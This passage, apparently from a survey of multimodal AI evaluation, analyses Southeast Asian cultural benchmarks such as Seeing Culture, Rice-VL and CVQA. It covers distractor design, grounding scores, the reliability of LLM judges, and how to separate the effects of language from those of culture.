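Satar and colleagues went further and told their question writers not to use AI at all. Their Seeing Culture Benchmark has 1,065 images of 138 cultural artifacts from Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. The artifact categories are music, games, dance, celebrations and weddings. The team also wanted to include Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste but could not find enough concepts or qualified annotators.

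The writers came from a freelancing platform, three each for Myanmar and the Philippines and two for each of the other countries. They had to ask about an artifact's symbolism or significance without naming the artifact, and they could not use templates. A typical question asks which image is associated with a Thai wedding artifact that symbolises the spiritual connection and blessings given to the couple. The answer is the *mongkhon*, a double headband that joins the pair. The team dropped a question about a Burmese harp because it only described the harp's hollow wooden body, and one about marbles as a symbol of childhood nostalgia because many games would fit that description.

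Earlier in the process, ChatGPT suggested the cultural concepts, and two or three local people per country refined the list, keeping only the concepts they all agreed on. Practices missing from ChatGPT's training data were therefore less likely to be included, which may have made the benchmark easier for models with similar training data, especially OpenAI's.

For each concept, the team collected 150 pictures from Google Images, about 20,000 in total. They removed irrelevant, artificial and duplicate pictures, which left about 4,000. They then discarded pictures in which the artifact was hidden or filled the frame, and preferred pictures that also showed other objects that could cause confusion. One picture, for example, shows Philippine *bandurrias* on the left and Spanish guitars on the right.

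Having people write the questions costs more and makes a dataset slower to expand, as Satar and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to say how much better the human-written questions are, because neither team had both people and a model write questions for the same pictures. In their written instructions, one team asked GPT-4 to make the questions difficult, whereas the other asked freelancers to link a meaning to a particular object.

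### Same question, different wrong answers

In the Seeing Culture Benchmark, the four options are images. The model picks one, and only if it is correct does the model then locate the artifact in it. The writers produced 1,093 distinct questions, and a program turned them into 3,178 test items by pairing them with different wrong images.

All distractors come from the same category as the correct answer, so a wedding object is shown with other wedding objects. In Type 1, they also come from the same country. The program searches for the most similar eligible images, and if it can't find a usable set of three, it picks distractors at random under the same rules. In Type 2, the distractors come from other countries. Type 3 mixes the two, typically by keeping the correct image and one distractor from a Type 1 item and adding two images from the Type 2 pool.

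For the Thai headband, Type 1 would show four Thai wedding objects, and the model would have to know which one carries the blessing. Type 2 would show one Thai wedding object and three from other countries, such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar. Because the question includes the word "Thai", a model could answer correctly by picking the picture that looks Thai. On questions that name the country, a model that recognised countries perfectly but knew nothing else would score 25% on Type 1, 100% on Type 2 and about 50% on Type 3.

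Satar and colleagues tested ten models. The mean IoU, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how well a model located the artifact in the pictures it had chosen correctly. A dash means the paper gives no value.

| Model | Type 1: same country (%) | Type 2: different countries (%) | Type 3: mixed (%) | All items (%) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.7 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 31.8 |
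| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.1 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.2 | 61.5 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 47.2 |
| MiniCPM 2.6 | 28.3 | 34.7 | 32.9 | 32.1 | – |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 30.8 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 26.4 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 24.7 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.6 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 24.2 | – |
| Idefics2 8B | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
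| InstructBLIP 7B | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 | – |

The four strongest models gained 17 to 22 points when the distractors came from other countries. Two of the weaker ones, LLaVA-OneVision and Llama 3.2, stayed close to chance whatever the distractors were.

On 664 questions that appear in all three types, o3 scored 75.8% on Type 1 and 92.2% on Type 2, a difference of about 109 correct answers. Because the questions were the same, the distractors must have caused the difference. Different questions could explain part of the overall gain, because the program dropped 259 of the 1,093 questions from Type 1 and 253 from Type 2. Each image could serve as an option only a limited number of times, so the program ran out of usable distractors for those questions.

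Satar and colleagues mostly attribute the gain to country clues in the questions, and the headband example shows how such a clue would work. The gain could also arise because objects from one country look more alike, or because some Type 1 pictures are ambiguous. The team preferred scenes with several cultural objects, so a photograph chosen for one Thai wedding object could have another in the background. Running the questions again without the country names would test whether the clues explain the gain, and the human baseline the team plans would help show whether the pictures are ambiguous.

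Type 1 is therefore the better measure of detailed cultural knowledge. In one Type 1 question, every model failed to identify the Indonesian wedding accessory whose name refers to confining worldly lust. The options were a *janur* (a palm-leaf decoration), a *tumpeng* (a cone of rice), a *keris* (a dagger) and a *siger* (a bridal crown). Tanawpamana, the benchmark of Philippine heritage sites, also has easy and hard sets of distractors.

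Some of the questions are missing because of an "avoid list", which stops the program from using near-identical artifacts as distractors for one another. If the answer is the Indonesian *sape*, a plucked lute, the other options cannot include the Malaysian *sape* or the Philippine *kudyapi*. The list keeps the answer key fair, but it also removes some of the hardest cross-border distinctions, which probably makes Type 2 easier.

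The dropped questions probably also came disproportionately from cultures with few images, because distractors run out first for those cultures. Every model's score for Cambodia is a multiple of 1/22, which implies that only 22 of the 3,178 items are Cambodian. The paper notes that o3 did best on Cambodia, with 100%, but a model whose true accuracy was 85% would get all 22 right about one time in 36.

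### Right picture, wrong place

The second stage is meant to check whether the model had a good reason for its choice. A model that knows which dancer is the king should be able to mark him. o3 was the strongest model in the first stage, but its mean IoU in the second was 31.8, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a far smaller model, reached 47.2.

The two averages cover different pictures, because each model had to locate artifacts only where it had already answered correctly. Qwen's average leaves out the 46% of items it got wrong, which may well have been the harder ones. If every wrong first-stage answer counts as an IoU of zero, o3 averages about 27.1 and Qwen about 25.4, so the small model no longer leads.

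Even so, 31.8 is low. To investigate why, Satar and colleagues named the artifact in the prompt for Type 1, so that the model no longer had to work out what to look for.

| Model | Mean IoU, artifact described | Mean IoU, artifact named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.9 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.6 | 30.8 |

Naming the artifact raised scores by about 16 points on average, which is evidence that working out the target was part of the difficulty. For example, when asked to mark the king in a picture of the Indonesian dance Reog Ponorogo, o3 picked the right picture but drew its box around a different character, the *warok*. This was a cultural error rather than an imprecisely drawn box.

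But the scores stayed low even with the name. Gemini's 30.8 could mean that it did not know what the named object looks like, or that it was bad at drawing boxes around anything. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second explanation, using photographs of ordinary objects. They first asked GPT-4o for box coordinates directly. They then divided the picture into a grid, asked which cells contained the object, discarded the rest and repeated the process on what was left. On a 100-point precision score, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more, GPT-4o got 17.7 with direct coordinates and 60.6 with the grid, so it could often tell where the object was even when it could not give the coordinates.

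Models also write coordinates in different ways. *Robix* (2025) reports that the models it compared could not follow one common format for boxes, so the evaluators had to adapt the prompt to each. If a model writes positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the scoring program reads them as pixels, a correct box ends up in the wrong place.

The newest models are much better at drawing boxes around objects. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding ordinary objects from a description and scored box accuracy out of 100. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.8, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, averaged 75.2. The small gap suggests that drawing boxes depends heavily on specific training, which could also explain why Qwen did well on the Seeing Culture Benchmark. That benchmark's published scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and testing a model that draws boxes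 well on ordinary objects would give a clearer result.

A low mean IoU by itself is therefore weak evidence of poor cultural reasoning. The 16-point drop when the name is missing is better evidence, because the pictures and the drawing skill stay the same. The *Cultural Moment Benchmark* separates the steps more fully by scoring naming, recognition and locating separately. Its task is to locate a moment in a video instead of an object in a picture, and recognising a concept had little effect on whether a model could locate the moment. Even the strongest closed models got all three steps right less than 30% of the time.

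### Scores below chance

InstructBLIP got 10.9% of the Seeing Culture items right and Idefics2 got 12.2%. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four positions, so always picking the first picture would score about 25%. With 3,178 items, random variation cannot explain a shortfall of 14 points.

InstructBLIP's below-chance scores are more likely to come from unusable answers than from misleading distractors. If the distractors were misleading it, its score should change with the type of distractor, but it scored between 10.3% and 11.1% on all three types. A model that named a valid option 43% of the time, and guessed at random among the four, would score about 11%. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found similar behaviour on a task that asks for an object's coordinates. InstructBLIP returned no meaningful coordinates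 in most cases. When asked to locate a large poster leaning against a wall, for example, it repeated the request as a question.

Gemini Pro Vision had a related problem on SEA-VQA. It often gave several options, such as "a, b", although the prompt asked for one, which may explain its score of 17.6% on Vietnam. Scores like this show that a model could not answer in the required format, but they don't establish what it knows about Vietnam. Evaluators can separate formatting errors from gaps in knowledge by reporting how many answers were unusable.

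### Memes as a test of reasoning

Most of these questions still test knowledge of a fact, such as which headband carries a blessing. *SEA-MU*, a proposed benchmark for Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian contexts, uses memes to test more than recall. It is an open-ended VQA test, so a model cannot find the answer by eliminating options.

A hypothetical Thai meme shows a street under knee-deep water with the caption "The new canal is finally open". To explain it, a model has to read the Thai, see that the "canal" is a flooded street, know that people often complain about such floods, and combine these to recognize a joke about the authorities. The work is still in progress, and its evidence so far comes from preliminary experiments on annotated Thai memes, in which open-source VLMs struggled to reason effectively.

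That result does not show that reasoning is the weak point, since the model could have failed at an earlier step. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, concludes that most failures in its tests came from gaps in cultural knowledge. It tested 17 language models on whether one statement about Southeast Asian culture follows from another. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped only a little, while regional training and prompts that drew attention to the culture improved the scores.

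Multiple-choice questions can make it easier to find the step where a model failed. *MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues) has over 9,000 multiple-choice questions about memes, covering seven aspects of understanding. SEA-MU could do something similar by asking separately what the caption says, what the picture shows and why the combination is funny. It could also give the model the missing background and ask again. If the model then explained the joke, it had probably lacked the knowledge rather than the reasoning ability.

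## Scoring free-text answers and marked regions

Scoring a multiple-choice test only requires comparing letters. When a model writes its own answer, someone has to decide whether "noodle soup with coconut, from Laos" is close enough to khao poon. People from the country would be the best markers, but six models answering 28,000 questions under two prompts produce more than 300,000 answers, which is too many to mark by hand. Benchmark makers therefore usually use a program to mark them, and the program's rules can raise or lower a model's score even when its answers stay the same.

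### What exact matching misses

The traditional rule is exact matching, which counts a model's answer as correct only if it is the same string as one of the annotators' reference answers. The rule is easy to compute and gives the same result every time, but it works poorly for Southeast Asian names. The Philippine lute *kudyapi* is also spelled *kutyapi* and *kutiyapi*, and an annotator might have written "boat lute". A model that answers "a two-stringed lute from Mindanao" would score zero against all of these.

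*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) measured how often exact matching misjudges answers on general VQA datasets. Five people judged each of about 22,100 model answers. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five accepted an answer that exact matching gave little or no credit. The opposite error, crediting an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.7%.

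They also sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, sometimes assigning several causes to one answer. In 34% the question had more than one good answer, in 28% the model gave more or less detail than the annotators, and in 21% it used a synonym. Differences in word form or formatting, such as a plural, accounted for only 6%, so cleaning up the strings would correct few of the rejections. The shares may well differ for regional photographs, where one object can have names in several languages.

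### A language model as the marker

Mañas and colleagues proposed a metric called LAVE, in which a judge model does the marking. The judge receives the question, the reference answers, the answer to be marked and eight worked examples. It writes a short reason and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score

s = (r − 1)/2

An answer can therefore earn 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for incomplete or ambiguous answers. The judge does not see the picture, and giving it a description of the picture made almost no difference overall. In one example, a model answered "american" when asked which country's flag a picture showed. The reference answers were "usa" and "united states of america", so exact matching scored the answer 0, while LAVE scored it 1.

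With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human judgements, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The correlation was 0.60 for exact matching and 0.64 for a version of it that tolerates small spelling differences. With two open models as judges, LAVE's correlations were 0.64 and 0.65, hardly better than the spelling-tolerant version.

The judge also made a new kind of error when it accepted "sink" as the name of a particular kind of sink and "refrigerator" as the answer to what a device does. A Southeast Asian equivalent would be accepting "noodle soup" for khao poon. If models give generic answers most often for the least familiar cultures, a lenient judge will inflate their scores most for those cultures.

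### Rice-VL and its scores by country

Pranav and colleagues adapted LAVE for Rice-VL, which has about 7,000 images and over 28,000 English questions. The questions are open-ended, true/false or fill-in-the-blank, and cover 14 categories, including food, clothing, marriage customs, transport and notable people.

The team collected the images from the web, with ten topics per category and 5 to 25 images per topic. Covering all 11 countries this way would take at least 7,700 images, so coverage must be incomplete. GPT-4 drafted two questions per image from each image's metadata, and annotators wrote the rest. Six annotators worked for 720 hours in total, or about a minute and a half per question. All were from Southeast Asia, but six people are too few to include a native of each of the 11 countries.

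The table gives the published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for prompts that did not mention the region.

| Country | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B | Ovis 2 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ola 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Cambodia | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Indonesia | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Laos | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
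| Malaysia | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Myanmar | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Philippines | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Singapore | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Thailand | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Timor-Leste | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Vietnam | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

All six models scored lowest on Timor-Leste. Claude 3 Opus scored highest for every country except Indonesia, where GPT-4o was 0.01 ahead. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024 and the other three from early 2025, so none of the scores are for current models. Four of the six models scored lower on Vietnam than on Cambodia, so the scores do not simply follow country size. The questions may also be harder for some countries than for others.

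### How SEA-LAVE adds up

Pranav and colleagues call their version of the metric SEA-LAVE. It combines three marks:

SEA-LAVE = (TU + CU + CI/2)/3

TU (text understanding) is 1 if the answer fits the expected topic, and CU (cultural understanding) is 1 if it shows relevant cultural knowledge. CI (country identification) is for naming the country. In the judge's instructions, CI ranges from 0 to 2, with 1 for naming another country in the region. The paper's text describes all three as 0 or 1, but that would cap the score at 0.83, and the paper reports scores as high as 0.87, which the 0-to-2 scale allows. The table applies that scale to made-up answers about a picture of khao poon.

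| Answer | TU | CU | CI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khao poon, a festive noodle soup from Laos | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Khao poon, a festive noodle soup from Thailand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Khao poon, a festive noodle soup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Grilled fish from Laos | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Laksa from Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

A model that identifies every dish but never mentions a country scores 0.67, the same as a model that answers two-thirds of the questions perfectly and gives worthless answers to the rest.

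Random guessing also scores above zero on SEA-LAVE. A model with no relevant knowledge that names one of the 11 countries at random earns a CI of 2 one time in 11 and a CI of 1 otherwise, for an average score of about 0.18. The four open models scored between 0.17 and 0.21 on Timor-Leste, close to the score from guessing.

The judge's instructions include the question, the answer, the topic and the country, but no reference answer, although LAVE was designed to use one. For true/false items, the judge must score the model's explanation, but the printed template has no place for the original statement or for whether it was true. A model could therefore give the wrong verdict with a well-informed explanation and still get full marks.

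### What the location cue changes

Pranav and colleagues ran the questions under two prompts. One included "This is a global setting" and encouraged worldwide reasoning, and the other included the location cue "This is a Southeast Asian setting". They report that the cue improved results markedly, but its effect varied greatly between models. The averages below are calculated from the published scores, with the 11 countries weighted equally.

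| Model | Average, global prompt | Average, regional prompt | Countries up / down | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.65 | 0.67 | 5 / 6 | 0.10 (Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar) | 0.08 (Philippines) |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.70 | 10 / 1 | 0.45 (Timor-Leste) | 0.23 (Thailand) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 9 / 1 | 0.10 (Vietnam) | 0.04 (Cambodia) |
| Ovis 2 8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 8 / 3 | 0.20 (Vietnam) | 0.09 (Brunei, Myanmar) |
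| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 7 / 3 | 0.21 (Malaysia) | 0.13 (Myanmar) |
| Ola 7B | 0.43 | 0.70 | 11 / 0 | 0.30 (Brunei, Laos) | none |

One sentence in the prompt moved Ola from last place to level with GPT-4o. Its gains were similar in every country, between 0.21 and 0.30, and it would be odd for its cultural knowledge to improve by nearly the same amount for Malaysia and Timor-Leste. Naming the right country can add at most 0.33, so this is what one would expect if Ola rarely named the right country under the global prompt and usually did under the regional one. It could have done so by listing several countries, since under the true/false instructions an answer gets full country marks whenever the correct country is among those listed.

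The cue can also change what a model recognises. The paper's appendix shows a picture of Thaipusam, a Tamil Hindu festival. Without the cue, GPT-4o labelled it Carnival and suggested Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Colombia. With the cue, it named Thaipusam and suggested Malaysia, Singapore and India. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described an unnamed traditional dance without the cue and Indonesia's Kecak dance with it, which was more specific but still wrong.

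Claude 3 Opus also went from mentioning an unnamed festival to naming Thaipusam, but it did not name a country either time, so SEA-LAVE would give its improved answer at most 0.67. If Claude often answered this way, its nearly flat average could hide a real improvement in recognition.

GPT-4o's gain on Timor-Leste, from 0.26 to 0.71, looks like stronger evidence of better understanding. Naming countries can't account for the whole gain, and at least 0.12 of it must have come from the other two marks. However, GPT-4o's score for Thailand, which is next to Timor-Leste in the table, fell from 0.72 to 0.49 under the same cue. If the two regional scores were swapped by mistake, Thailand would have stayed almost unchanged at 0.71 and Timor-Leste would have risen by 0.23, much more in line with GPT-4o's other results. Nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake, and its text also describes Timor-Leste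 as a strength of GPT-4o, but it would be worth checking the original outputs before relying on either number.

Publishing TU, CU and CI separately would be the simplest way to test what the cue does. If only CI rose, the cue mainly made models name countries. Another run could require exactly one country in every answer. It could also add a prompt that doesn't mention the setting, because the word "global" may itself push models towards places such as Brazil. Researchers could also give the Southeast Asian cue with pictures of Carnival in Trinidad. A model that then answered "Thaipusam" would be following the prompt rather than the picture.

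### How far to trust the judge

Pranav and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge for Rice-VL, rather than a proprietary system, so that others could reproduce the scoring. But Qwen is also one of the six models tested, and judge models can favour their own answers. There is no obvious sign of this here, since Qwen had the second-lowest average score under the global prompt and the lowest under the regional one, although a different judge might have scored it even lower.

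A more serious problem is that the judge may lack the knowledge to score these answers. Qwen scored only 0.20 on Timor-Leste as a test-taker, but was also used to judge whether other models' answers about Timor-Leste showed cultural knowledge. It was given the topic and the country, but no facts to check an explanation against. *CuRe* (2025), a study of AI-generated cultural images, found a similar weakness in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which needed real reference images to judge reliably and invented cultural details, often about the Global South. Some of Timor-Leste's low scores could therefore be the judge's errors.

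Small models are also weak judges in general. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on choosing the better of two answers about an image, in 25 languages. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer than the Rice-VL judge and about the same size, chose correctly 62.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of judgements raised its accuracy by 14 points.

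The language of the answers made little difference for the two Southeast Asian languages in that test. GPT-5 scored 81.0% in Indonesian and 80.8% in Vietnamese, against 81.7% in English. But Indonesian and Vietnamese are among the region's better-resourced languages, and the test items were translations from English. The test did not include Burmese, Khmer or Lao.

Evidence on using a model to score free-text answers is encouraging for text written for the region. For *SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), native linguists wrote 300 open-ended text questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, and a linguist for each language compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. When ties counted as a verdict, GPT-4o agreed with the linguists 64.9% of the time, against 33.3%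 for guessing. Without ties, agreement was 91.3%.

The second figure leaves out close calls, so it overstates how dependable the judge would be on a typical pair. Agreement was lowest in Vietnamese, at 58.7% with ties. Each language had only one linguist, so the study can't show how often two native speakers would have disagreed.

LLM judges can do much worse in languages with less training data. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' verdicts in English with their verdicts in other languages. On mathematics answers, Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English verdicts no better than chance (kappa = 0.002). Telugu is a major Indian language, so a poor result for Lao would not be surprising.

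*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judge models' scores with those of native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The two sets of scores correlated moderately for grammar (0.46) but not significantly for language correctness (0.16). On language correctness, the judge models ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much larger and newer Russian model, while native speakers ranked it below. Checks against native speakers are most needed where the judge model is likely to be weakest, but they are not yet routine. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource evaluation, found widespread reliance on a single judge model and a tendency to trust it too much.

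### Checking a judge country by country

A single agreement figure for the whole region is not enough, because a judge that is stricter about one country can create a gap that does not exist. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy will be

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on both Thailand and Timor-Leste, and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers about either country. If the judge accepts 95% of the right answers about Thailand but only 75% of those about Timor-Leste, the reported scores will be 61% and 49%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

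To detect this, at least two people from each country could mark the same sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 100 answers per country and agreement of around 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 points. The sample should include deliberately bad answers, such as a generic description or a fluent explanation with an invented fact, because natural samples may contain too few. If a and b differ between countries, researchers can rearrange the formula to correct the scores.

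Scores also depend on who the markers are. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five Chinese annotators to rate pictures of food, fashion and architecture on questions of taste or appropriateness. Annotators agreed well within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). Six recent multimodal judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely gave low ratings, so they tended to agree with whichever group was more generous. Identifying a dish is much less subjective. But on contested matters such as the Cambodian *sbai* and the Thai *sabai*, a judge that agrees with Thai markers may disagree with Cambodian ones, and a single average across both groups would not show the difference.

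Better instructions, such as the lists of minimum facts that Zheng and colleagues gave their judge, can also reduce how much the judge has to know. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a similar approach in an updated text-only benchmark suite, where models write responses to everyday Filipino situations and a judge marks them against criteria written for each prompt. The evaluators ran every model eight times and calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the prompts. These intervals show how much a score might vary with different runs or prompts, but they don't account for the judge's bias, since a judge can make the same mistake every time and still give stable scores.

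### Marked regions

Visual grounding needs no judge model, because a program can calculate the overlap between the model's rectangle and the correct one. Rice-VL's grounding task has 990 images in 95 subcategories, including ceremonial clothing, dances and religious artifacts. A text prompt tells the model what to find, whereas the Seeing Culture Benchmark requires the model to choose the right picture first. Pranav and colleagues tested six models on grounding, of which only Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also tested on question answering.

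| Country | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, question score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean IoU | Best mean IoU of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 0.44 | 0.531 | 0.546 |
| Cambodia | 0.53 | 0.312 | 0.317 |
| Indonesia | 0.62 | 0.494 | 0.551 |
| Laos | 0.38 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| Malaysia | 0.58 | 0.510 | 0.548 |
| Myanmar | 0.49 | 0.412 | 0.469 |
| Philippines | 0.43 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Singapore | 0.57 | 0.527 | 0.555 |
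| Thailand | 0.64 | 0.498 | 0.531 |
| Timor-Leste | 0.20 | 0.428 | 0.438 |
| Vietnam | 0.42 | 0.390 | 0.440 |

Qwen's scores for answering questions and for locating things in pictures are only weakly correlated (about 0.18) across the 11 countries. It located things slightly better in Lao pictures than in Thai ones, although its question score was far lower for Laos. A model may find a headdress by its shape without knowing who wears it or why. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B also beat the 7B version at locating things in eight countries, which is hard to explain if that task mainly measures cultural knowledge.

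The size of the object affects the score too. If a model draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.82 for an object 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 20 pixels wide. Pranav and colleagues found higher scores for clothing, transport and festivals than for religious practices and painting, and they attribute this partly to large, clearly visible objects. Object size could also help explain Cambodia's low scores, since there are only about 90 images per country on average. Asking the models to mark ordinary objects of the same size in the same pictures would show how much of the difference has to do with culture.

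## Separating the effect of language from the effect of culture

Rice-VL asks all its questions in English, so a model's low score for Laos doesn't measure how well it would answer questions in Lao. If a benchmark asked only Lao questions about Lao pictures, its results couldn't be used to tell whether a wrong answer came from the language, the culture or both.

### Four scores instead of one

The simplest way to separate the effects of language and culture is to test a model on two sets of images, one showing regional content and the other showing comparison content, and to ask every question once in English and once in a local language. The hypothetical scores below are for a model that answers 400 questions about Thai festivals and 400 equally hard questions about French ones.

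| | Asked in English | Asked in Thai | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French festivals | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Thai festivals | 64% | 62% | 2 points |
| Cultural gap | 24 points | 16 points | |

The difference between the two language gaps is called the interaction:

(88 − 78) − (64 − 62) = 8 points

Subtracting one cultural gap from the other gives the same result. Here, switching to Thai lowers performance much less on Thai festivals than on French ones, perhaps because the model learned a lot about Thai festivals from Thai text.

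A researcher who used only the Thai pictures would find a language gap of 2 points and might conclude that the model handles Thai almost as well as English. A researcher who asked questions only in English would find a cultural gap of 24 points, although the gap is 16 points when the questions are in Thai.

The interaction is harder to estimate than either gap because it combines the errors of four scores. If those errors were independent, 400 questions per score would give a margin of error of about 8 points, as large as the interaction. The margin is usually smaller when the same questions are asked in both languages, since a question that is hard in English tends to be hard in Thai too.

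### How the comparison can go wrong

If the French questions are easier than the Thai ones, the cultural gap will look too large. The language gaps are more reliable, because each compares scores on the same questions in two languages. But they shrink when a model scores close to chance. If a model scores 27% in English on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%, its score is unlikely to be much lower in Khmer.

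Poor translation affects the language gap, and the direction of translation can also bias the interaction. Suppose the questions about Thai festivals are written in Thai and translated into English, while those about French festivals are written in English and translated into Thai. Translation errors will then lower the English score on Thai festivals and the Thai score on French festivals. Both changes increase the interaction, so the model would appear to answer questions about Thai culture better in Thai even if it didn't. Writing half of each set in each language would avoid this.

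Some words have no English equivalent. A translator could write the Thai word *mongkhon* in Latin letters, a spelling a model may never have seen, or replace it with "a double headband that joins the couple", which makes the English question easier. Both versions differ in difficulty from the Thai original.

### Dual evaluation in text

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to text in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, calling it dual evaluation. They took question templates about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool, and filled in different countries. Each question names its country, so a model can be asked about the United States in Indonesian or about Indonesia in English.

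The test has 9,500 items in seven languages, including Indonesian and Sundanese, a language of West Java. Eight language models from 2024 or earlier wrote short answers. When asked in English, they did best on American culture and scored lower on cultures whose languages have less training data. When asked in Spanish, they still generally did better on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 74.5 on the United States and 58.9 on Spain.

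But on questions about some countries, the models did better in the local language than in English. They averaged 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, and the local language had an 8.8-point advantage for China. For Iran, they scored about 1 point lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues call the local-language advantage "cultural-linguistic synergy".

Part of the Indonesian advantage could come from translation. The questions about Indonesia were originally in Indonesian and those about the United States in English, an arrangement that can create a false interaction. The reference answers were also translated. If Indonesians named a snack that has no settled English name, a model could give a good English answer that did not match the translated one. People checked the quality of the new translations, but the 15.7-point figure is still best read as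 the combined effect of knowledge, translation and scoring.

Ying and colleagues also looked inside the models. They recorded which neurons were highly active when a model answered a question in English and in a local language, and calculated

share = neurons active only in the local language / all neurons active in the local language

If 1,000 neurons were active for the Indonesian version of a question and 700 of those were also active for the English version, the share active only for the Indonesian version would be 30%. This share tended to be higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States. That fits the idea that models store some cultural knowledge in a form that is easier to reach in the local language, although it doesn't show that these neurons produced the better answers.

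The tests used no images, so the results do not show whether a VLM would gain as much. A model that mistakes a photo of khao poon for laksa may make the same mistake when prompted in Lao, even if it was trained on a lot of Lao text about the dish.

### CVQA: the same question in two languages

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) provides each question in a local language and in English, but has no comparison images. Fluent speakers who knew the local culture wrote four-option questions in their own language and translated them into English by hand. The dataset has 10,374 questions in 39 combinations of country and language. The languages for Indonesia include Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues also list the Philippines and Singapore as covered. No questions are in Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese script, so CVQA cannot measure a language gap for most of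 mainland Southeast Asia.

The published scores pool all 30 countries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | English (%) | Local language (%) | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6 | 35.5 | 14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 42.7 | 30.6 | 12.1 |
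| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 39.3 | 32.7 | 6.6 |
| M-CLIP | 38.0 | 33.7 | 4.3 |
| mBLIP-mT0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 0.4 |

Even in 2024, the two strongest models had almost no language gap on average. mBLIP-mT0 also had almost no gap, but its accuracy was close to the 25% chance level in both languages. The averages can also hide poor performance in individual languages, and Romero and colleagues single out Javanese and Breton as especially difficult.

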